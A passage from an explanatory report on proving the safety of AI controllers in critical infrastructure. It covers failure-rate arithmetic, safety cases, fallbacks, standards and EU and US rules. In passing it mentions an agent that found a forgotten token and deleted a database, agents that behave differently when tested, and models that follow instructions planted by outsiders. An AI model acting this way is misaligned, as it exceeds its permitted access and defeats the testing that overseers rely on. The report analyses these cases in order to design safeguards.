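| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

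These limits apply to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial equipment, explains that engineers add up the failure rates of all the parts. If the sensor has 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the logic unit 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the valve 5 × 10⁻⁸, each part meets the limit for SIL 3, but their total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ meets only the limit for SIL 2.

Regular testing matters as much as good parts. Suppose a trip device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours. A fault lasts T/2 hours on average before a test finds it, so the chance that the device is out of order when needed is about

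λT / 2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044, within SIL 2. With a test every five years, it is 0.022, and the same device reaches only SIL 1.

These calculations work for hardware because engineers have records of how often relays and valves fail. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. The standard therefore also prescribes how to develop and check software, more strictly at higher levels. A neural network fits neither approach well. There are no failure records for its individual weights, and nobody wrote its behaviour line by line for a reviewer to inspect, so the remaining option is to run it and count the failures.

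### Three million hours without a failure

To show with 95% confidence that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, an operator would need 3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours without such a failure. This follows from the rule of three used in Utah's trial, which applies to hours as well as renewals if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The test would take one site 342 years, or a thousand sites about four months. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. For SIL 4, even the upper limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would take one site more than 34,000 years to prove.

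Zhan and colleagues ran their controller for 2,000 hours without breaching a safety or operating limit. That is a good result for an experiment, but it is less than a thousandth of 3 million hours. With 95% confidence, it rules out only rates of such breaches above 3/2,000 = 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 a year. Learning to control cooling takes much less time than proving that the controller is safe. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports another Google test, in which an agent learned to regulate a server floor safely in a few hours.

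Independent protection makes the proof far more manageable. Suppose the emergency trip fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed. The controller can then cause up to one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours, because

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Showing that the controller meets this easier target takes 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years at one site and about four months at ten. Engineers can test the trip directly, for example by heating its sensor. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests in a row would support the figure of one failure in 100.

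This multiplication is valid only if the controller and the trip fail independently. The trip therefore needs its own sensor, like the float switch in the water tank, and its own wiring and power supply. The controller must not be able to change the trip's settings.

### Updates, shared faults and hot summers

The calculation also assumes that the same controller runs throughout. In the building trials, engineers retrained the networks daily on the latest data. If each day's version counted as a new controller, gathering 3 million hours on one version would take 125,000 sites running for a day. With monthly updates, 1,000 sites would log about 720,000 hours per version, enough to rule out rates above roughly four per million hours.

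Most versions will behave much like the last, so treating every update as a completely new system is too strict. Without that rule, however, somebody has to show that each change was harmless. This is difficult because altering a few weights can affect a neural network's output in ways that are hard to trace.

Freezing the model does not solve the problem, because the plant also changes and the evidence goes out of date. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and scale build up, and regain it after cleaning. CISA calls the model's resulting loss of accuracy "model drift", and recommends setting thresholds at which a plant reverts to a system without AI. Retraining helps the model keep up with the plant, but weakens the evidence from earlier versions.

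Running many sites at once can also hide shared faults. One site observed for 342 years would go through 342 summers, but 1,000 sites in the northern hemisphere observed from October to January would go through none. If the model made a dangerous mistake only in extreme heat, the record could be perfect until the first heatwave, when many sites might fail together. In the building trials, the AI's advantage was smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment near full capacity leaves less room for clever choices, and the margin for error is probably smaller too.

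Data-centre workloads have also changed. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that cooling demand in Google's data centres was fairly stable. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* now advertises control for large groups of AI chips working in step, whose heat can presumably rise and fall together. A good record from 2018 would therefore be weak evidence about such a site.

### A safety case for the cooling plant

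A safety case brings the failure rates, tests and assumptions together. For a cooling plant, it might have these parts:

- The claim is that the servers will not overheat while the AI controls the plant.
- The context limits the claim to this building, a maximum server load, a range of outdoor temperatures and a particular version of the model.
- The argument is that the AI can send only settings within a tested range, that a separate trip restores full cooling if the air gets too hot, and that the ordinary automation can take over in time.
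- The evidence consists of test results for the range, records of the trip's yearly tests, and timed handovers on hot days at full load.
- A change procedure lists what would require a new review, such as a new chiller, a different sensor or a retrained model.

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) suggests that the operators of a large supercomputer would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser, and recommends explicit safety and plausibility checks. A safety case based on these checks can persuade operators who cannot examine the model.

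Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Operators make the same mistake if they trust a cooling controller because it has not failed yet.

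Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, propose that the writers of a case search for reasons it might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one. For the cooling plant, a reviewer might ask whether the trip and the controller share a power supply, and the writers would have to answer with a wiring diagram or a test.

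This reply is persuasive about the method. Leveson's approach also depends on engineers who are willing to look for problems, and a written case at least gives outsiders something to criticise. But a reviewer who is paid by the operator and working to a deadline may not search very hard. An independent reviewer with the power to delay the launch would probably reduce confirmation bias more than a better template would.

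### Standards and nuclear regulators

Standards bodies are still working out how AI fits into functional safety. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Existing methods work best for the second group, which includes the cooling plant's trip. The trip can be an ordinary device with a known failure rate, even though the controller is not.

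A technical report only gives information. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is to set requirements. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when a round of voting closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged from the original report, with added discussion of how security threats can affect safety.

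In their 2025 principles, CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If this advice applied to every setting, Google's controller would not meet it. A person approving 288 sets of adjustments a day would probably add less safety than the fixed limits do, although a person should still approve changes to the limits.

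Nuclear regulators have similar concerns. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They left open the use of AI, but distinguished uses by how much the AI does by itself and how serious a failure would be. They also acknowledged how hard it is to quantify an AI component's chance of failing, and looked to the design of the wider system to contain its failures. An AI tool that sorts maintenance records would be much easier to justify on this basis than one that decides when to shut down a reactor.

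### What carries over to language-model agents

A data centre could replace the cooling controller with a language-model agent that reads sensor data, weather forecasts and maintenance notes, then sends new settings. The local control system could still reject a water temperature of 60°F, the emergency trip would still work, and the ordinary automation could still take over. These three safeguards do not depend on the agent's reason for choosing a setting.

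The same protections suit agents outside industrial plants. The budget cap in the Beer Game was a fixed limit of this kind. A hospital could use a separate program to stop an agent's outgoing messages, and a purchasing agent could hand over to a simple reorder rule. Each fallback needs regular practice and has to do the essential work, because switching everything off is not always safe. In a data centre, for example, the servers would overheat if the cooling plant stopped.

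Hard limits protect best when an agent has few possible actions. The building controller had 12 settings, and engineers could check every combination against 59 rules. An agent that can write and run code has no fixed list of actions to check. The PocketOS agent found a forgotten token and deleted a database through a route nobody had planned for. An operator can restore much of the protection by giving the agent one tool that sends only those 12 settings, but must also keep other credentials and network connections out of its reach.

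Engineers also know far more about how cooling equipment fails than about how language models fail. A sensor can drift, stick or stop reporting, and a safety case can address each of these faults. A language model can misinterpret a note, make up a reading or follow instructions planted by an outsider, and no one has a complete list of such failures. The building controller received only numbers, so an attacker could falsify a temperature but could not give the controller written instructions.

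Repeating a test also proves less with a language model, because it can give different answers to the same input. A cooling network, apart from its deliberate experiments, gives the same predictions for the same readings until somebody retrains it. The developer may also update the language model on its own servers. An operator should insist on a fixed version and repeat the tests before accepting a new one, but even 3 million hours on a fixed version would be little evidence of how the agent would handle a kind of request it had never received.

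Introducing a controller in stages is still useful. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated liquid-cooling system for comparing learning controllers and AI agents, includes a plan for moving a controller into a real data centre. Developers first train the controller and build its guardrails in simulation, then test it with real hardware. Next, it runs in "shadow mode", receiving live data while the existing system stays in charge. Operators compare the two systems' decisions before they let the new controller act.

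Shadow mode would show how often a language-model agent proposes a forbidden setting, at no risk to the servers. It would not show what happens after the agent acts, because the plant keeps responding to the old controller. The agent therefore never has to respond to the results of its own mistakes, and in the Beer Game small differences grew into large ones through that kind of feedback. The first weeks of live control are still a test, so the trip and the fallback have to be working before live control begins.

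## Government rules for AI in critical infrastructure

Government agencies also want AI in industrial plants to have a working fallback. Nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary principles for such plants in December 2025, and six agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The European Union has passed binding rules for AI in critical infrastructure, but they start on 2 December 2027 and will not cover many systems like those in the earlier cases.

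### The 2025 principles for industrial plants

CISA and its partners wrote their principles for plant operators considering machine learning, language models or agents. They first advise operators to ask whether an established tool would do the job. They also list typical AI uses at each level of the Purdue model.

| Level | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Supplying data to train models |
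| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2, supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3, supervision of a site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Agents and language models that improve office work or analyse plant data |

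The list describes what operators do or could do, but it prohibits nothing. Connecting a language model to a level 1 controller would be unusual, but it would not break a rule.

In a fictional example, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. False alarms have to be rare, but even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and the system detects nine of them. If it also raises false alarms for 2% of the other 990, or about 20 generators, only nine of the roughly 29 alarms are real. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

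The only risk named in the example is replacing equipment too early. The tenth generator, which the system missed, could be a bigger problem if staff no longer inspect the machines themselves.

### Safety decisions and active control

The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions is about functional safety, so it clearly covers the decision to trigger an emergency shutdown. It less clearly covers a language model that summarises alarms for an operator who still makes the decision. But a summary that omits an important alarm may lead the operator to decide wrongly, and the agencies also warn about this kind of overreliance.

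Their advice to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is weaker than a ban. If a system only makes recommendations, engineers can review them under the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. If it adjusts equipment itself, the operator can require a person to step in when a reading crosses a safety threshold or another sensor disagrees. This works when the person has time to respond, as with a tank that takes an hour to overflow, but it would not have worked in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout.

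CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the plant, so that the AI system has no standing access to the plant's network. For example, a computer in a waterworks could send pump readings to an outside server through a device that carries data in only one direction. An AI system on that server could predict which pump will fail, but an attacker who took over the server would have no connection back to the pumps. The gateway that Claude found in Monterrey, by contrast, let staff control equipment from a web page.

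An agent that runs the pumps cannot work this way, because its commands have to get in. Staff could enter its recommendations by hand, but Google's staff found this too much work with the cooling system. Operators who want automatic control therefore have to give up some of this protection and depend more on fixed limits and on the fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation. The agencies advise operators to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

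### The 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of language-model agents into five groups:

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access, as with the procurement agent whose authority an intruder borrowed.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from the way an organisation sets up the system. In one scenario, a customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can use account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
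- **Behaviour risks** include agents that reach a goal in an unintended way or act differently when someone is testing them.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents and tools. For example, agents may choose a tool more often because its description is persuasive.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can trace an error. If one agent finds an invoice, another plans the payment and a third makes it, separate logs may not show where the wrong amount came from.

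The groups overlap. The PocketOS deletion involved a token with too much access, backups stored with the live data, and an agent that guessed. Fixing any one of these might have prevented most of the damage, but an investigator looking for a single broken part would miss the others. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control each other and how that control can fail even when every part works. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed the method with colleagues at MIT.

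The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest that organisations consider dropping low-value tasks instead of automating them.

### How companies' agents compare with the advice

Some organisations already use agents for tasks that are far from low-risk. The agencies write that agents support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve high-stakes actions. The agencies would have little need for these recommendations if they expected everyone to follow their stricter advice.

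| System | What it does | Comparison with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO's Genie | Advises control room staff, who make the decisions | Fits fairly well |
| Luma Health's agents | Prepare patients for procedures and pass clinical questions to nurses | Routine work, but it involves health information |
| C.H. Robinson's freight agents | Arrange shipments and pay carriers, mostly without staff | Each payment may be routine, but some are hard to recover |
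| Doctronic's agents | Recommend prescription renewals, which a doctor approves for now | Neither low-risk nor non-sensitive |

Under the guidance, organisations should judge an action by its likely impact and how easily they can reverse it, but there is no set threshold. C.H. Robinson could reasonably argue that one freight payment is low-risk, yet rare errors add up over a million payments. An organisation should therefore judge the combined risk of all its agents' actions, including what would happen if every agent made the same mistake.

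### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

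Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, check the training data, document the design, make human oversight possible, and keep monitoring the system after the sale. The operator must use the system as instructed and assign competent people to oversee it. For infrastructure systems, the provider normally assesses the system before sale without an outside inspector. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and fines can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

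The rules apply to fewer systems than the list of sectors suggests. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set three conditions for a system to be high-risk: it must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed services, and its operator must be a "critical entity" that the government has formally designated. A pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one without that designation, although small utilities often have the fewest staff to notice a fault.

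| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing it |
| Water and gas | Sensing water pressure | Predicting gas pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems still work |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand, where separate systems handle safety |

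Excluding the pipeline tool makes sense because its failure would not disable the protection. The same reasoning would probably exempt a cooling controller with an independent emergency shutdown. But the provider makes this judgement first, and could leave a dangerous system outside the rules if it wrongly believes the protection is independent.

The European Commission also describes an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could mislead companies, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it does not class the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This decision is harder to defend because harm also spread indirectly in the Iberian blackout, through a chain of companies and devices, most of which were only protecting their own equipment.

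The July regulation came after the draft guidelines and may change the answer. Under the European Union's new definition, safety components include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience. A court could decide that the forecasts are safety components. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

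### Systems that arrive before the deadline

High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can sell a thousand more of the same design in 2028 without meeting the new duties.

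This spares operators from replacing working equipment, but it also gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Language-model agents are a difficult case because replacing the model can completely change an agent's behaviour while the rest of the software stays the same. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the model alone is a significant change in design. If it is not, an agent could remain exempt while running on a model developed after 2027.

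### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

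Suppose a plan lets the maker of a sepsis alarm retrain it on new hospital data, provided that the alarm still detects enough cases in a fixed test. If the plan allows the detection rate to fall by one percentage point with each update, ten updates could lower it from 90% to 80%. Comparing every version with the original, rather than with the previous version, would prevent this decline.

In the EU, a certification company called a notified body must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of higher-risk devices. The AI Act adds a rule similar to the American one, under which changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start need no new assessment. It will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, according to the law firm Cooley. The details may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation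 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the list that connects them to the AI Act.

Planned changes work better for a manufacturer that trains its own model than for one that builds an agent on someone else's, because the second may not know what the next version will change. It could keep using the old version until it has tested the new one, if the supplier still offers the old one. These rules also protect patients only where regulators apply them, and regulators seem unlikely to do so in Utah's prescription trial.

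### The security duties of operators

Security laws apply to operators whether or not they use AI. The EU's NIS2 directive requires them to manage cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, and to report incidents by set deadlines. Companies that run the main North American grid must follow NERC's security standards, which control who can access important systems, among other things. American water utilities have lighter duties. Those that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but the law sets no detailed security standard for them.

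| Rules | Who must act | Who checks | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 principles and 2026 agent guidance | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure systems (from December 2027) | Mainly the provider; the operator oversees use | The provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NIS2 | Operators in listed sectors | National authorities | Fines; for the most important operators, the maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
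| NERC security standards | Companies that run the main grid | NERC and regional bodies such as Texas RE | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day |
| US device law | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration | Recall, seizure or court orders |
| EU device law | The manufacturer | Notified bodies and national authorities | Withdrawal from sale and national penalties |

### Why advice may not be enough

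An operator may ignore good advice because other people would pay for most of the damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major outage from 1% to 0.5%. An outage would cost the operator $20 million and its customers $500 million. The safeguard saves the operator an average of

0.005 × $20 million = $100,000

a year, so the operator loses money by installing it. For the operator and its customers together, the saving is

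0.005 × $520 million = $2.6 million

and the safeguard is well worth its cost. A binding rule or a large enough penalty could close that gap.

Voluntary advice can still have legal effects, because a customer can write it into a contract and a court can use it to decide whether a company was careful. The second use could matter in Australia if the government creates an offence of failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm by an AI model. Advice is also quicker to produce than binding standards. For example, NERC's voluntary guideline on data centres came out before the energy regulator had ordered binding ones.

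### When the supplier owns the model

A water utility cannot inspect or retrain a model that belongs to an AI company. CISA advises operators to get information and control through their contracts. The contract should require the supplier to list the AI in its products, warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A large power company might get these terms, but a utility with one IT person probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

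The AI Act gives operators and equipment makers more help. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. An operator that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component has less protection. It becomes the provider, with all of the provider's duties. The agent's original supplier would normally have to hand over documents, explain known failures and allow testing, but under the European Union's revised text it can avoid this by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

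That exception is fair to a supplier whose office assistant ends up controlling a chlorine pump. But a supplier could put the statement in every contract as a precaution, even if its sales staff encouraged such uses. Regulators could limit this by looking at how the company markets the product.

Supervision is also divided between national authorities and the European Commission. The EU's AI Office supervises many AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but national authorities supervise those used in critical infrastructure. The Commission remains responsible for the general-purpose model. If an agent mishandled water pressure in several countries, each national authority might see only one faulty installation, and the Commission would need reports from all of them to recognise a fault in the model.

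### No limit on one supplier's share

The two guidance documents and the AI Act set no limit on how much of a country's infrastructure may depend on one supplier or model. Competition law can block a merger or punish abuse of a dominant position, but a company can lawfully win most of a market by having the best product. A fault in that product could then affect most of the market at once.

A cap on each supplier's share would not prevent most utilities from depending on the same model. If four suppliers each serve a quarter of all utilities and three of them use the same model, that model serves 75% of utilities. A regulator would therefore have to measure each model's share as well as each supplier's. The national registers of high-risk infrastructure systems that the AI Act requires could help, but they leave out systems that count only as optimisation and do not show a supplier's position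 across Europe.

A limit could instead follow the grid's practice of preparing for the largest single loss. Suppose reserves can handle a sudden change of 3,000 MW, and each home battery can swing by 10 kW, from supplying 5 kW to drawing 5 kW. No single model should then control more than

3,000,000 kW / 10 kW = 300,000 batteries

unless something outside the model, such as a random delay, stops them from acting together. A market-share cap could force customers onto a worse product, but this limit would let a successful supplier keep growing if it added that protection or divided its customers between independent models.

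### The cost of strict rules

Rules can also keep useful systems out of service. Suppose an AI leak detector would prevent 40 burst water mains a year, each of which would cost $50,000. Delaying it a year for extra checks would then cost $2 million. If the checks have a 5% chance of preventing a serious failure, they are worth the delay only if that failure would cost more than $40 million. A failure that costly is plausible if the detector can shut off a city's water, but not if it only tells engineers where to dig.

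EU lawmakers found the AI Act more burdensome than expected and blamed this partly on late standards and unprepared national authorities. Without a standard, a company has to guess what evidence an authority will accept, so finishing the standards could shorten delays without weakening protection. Each EU country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, where companies can test AI under official supervision before selling it. A utility could use one to try the leak detector on a few streets while engineers kept control of the valves.

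Slow approval can also be dangerous after a system is in service, because attackers may have months to exploit a flaw if the security fix needs the same review as a new feature. A regulator could let the supplier release an urgent fix after a short set of tests, if the operator can return to the old version and a full review follows. The supplier should not be able to include unrelated changes to the model in the same update.
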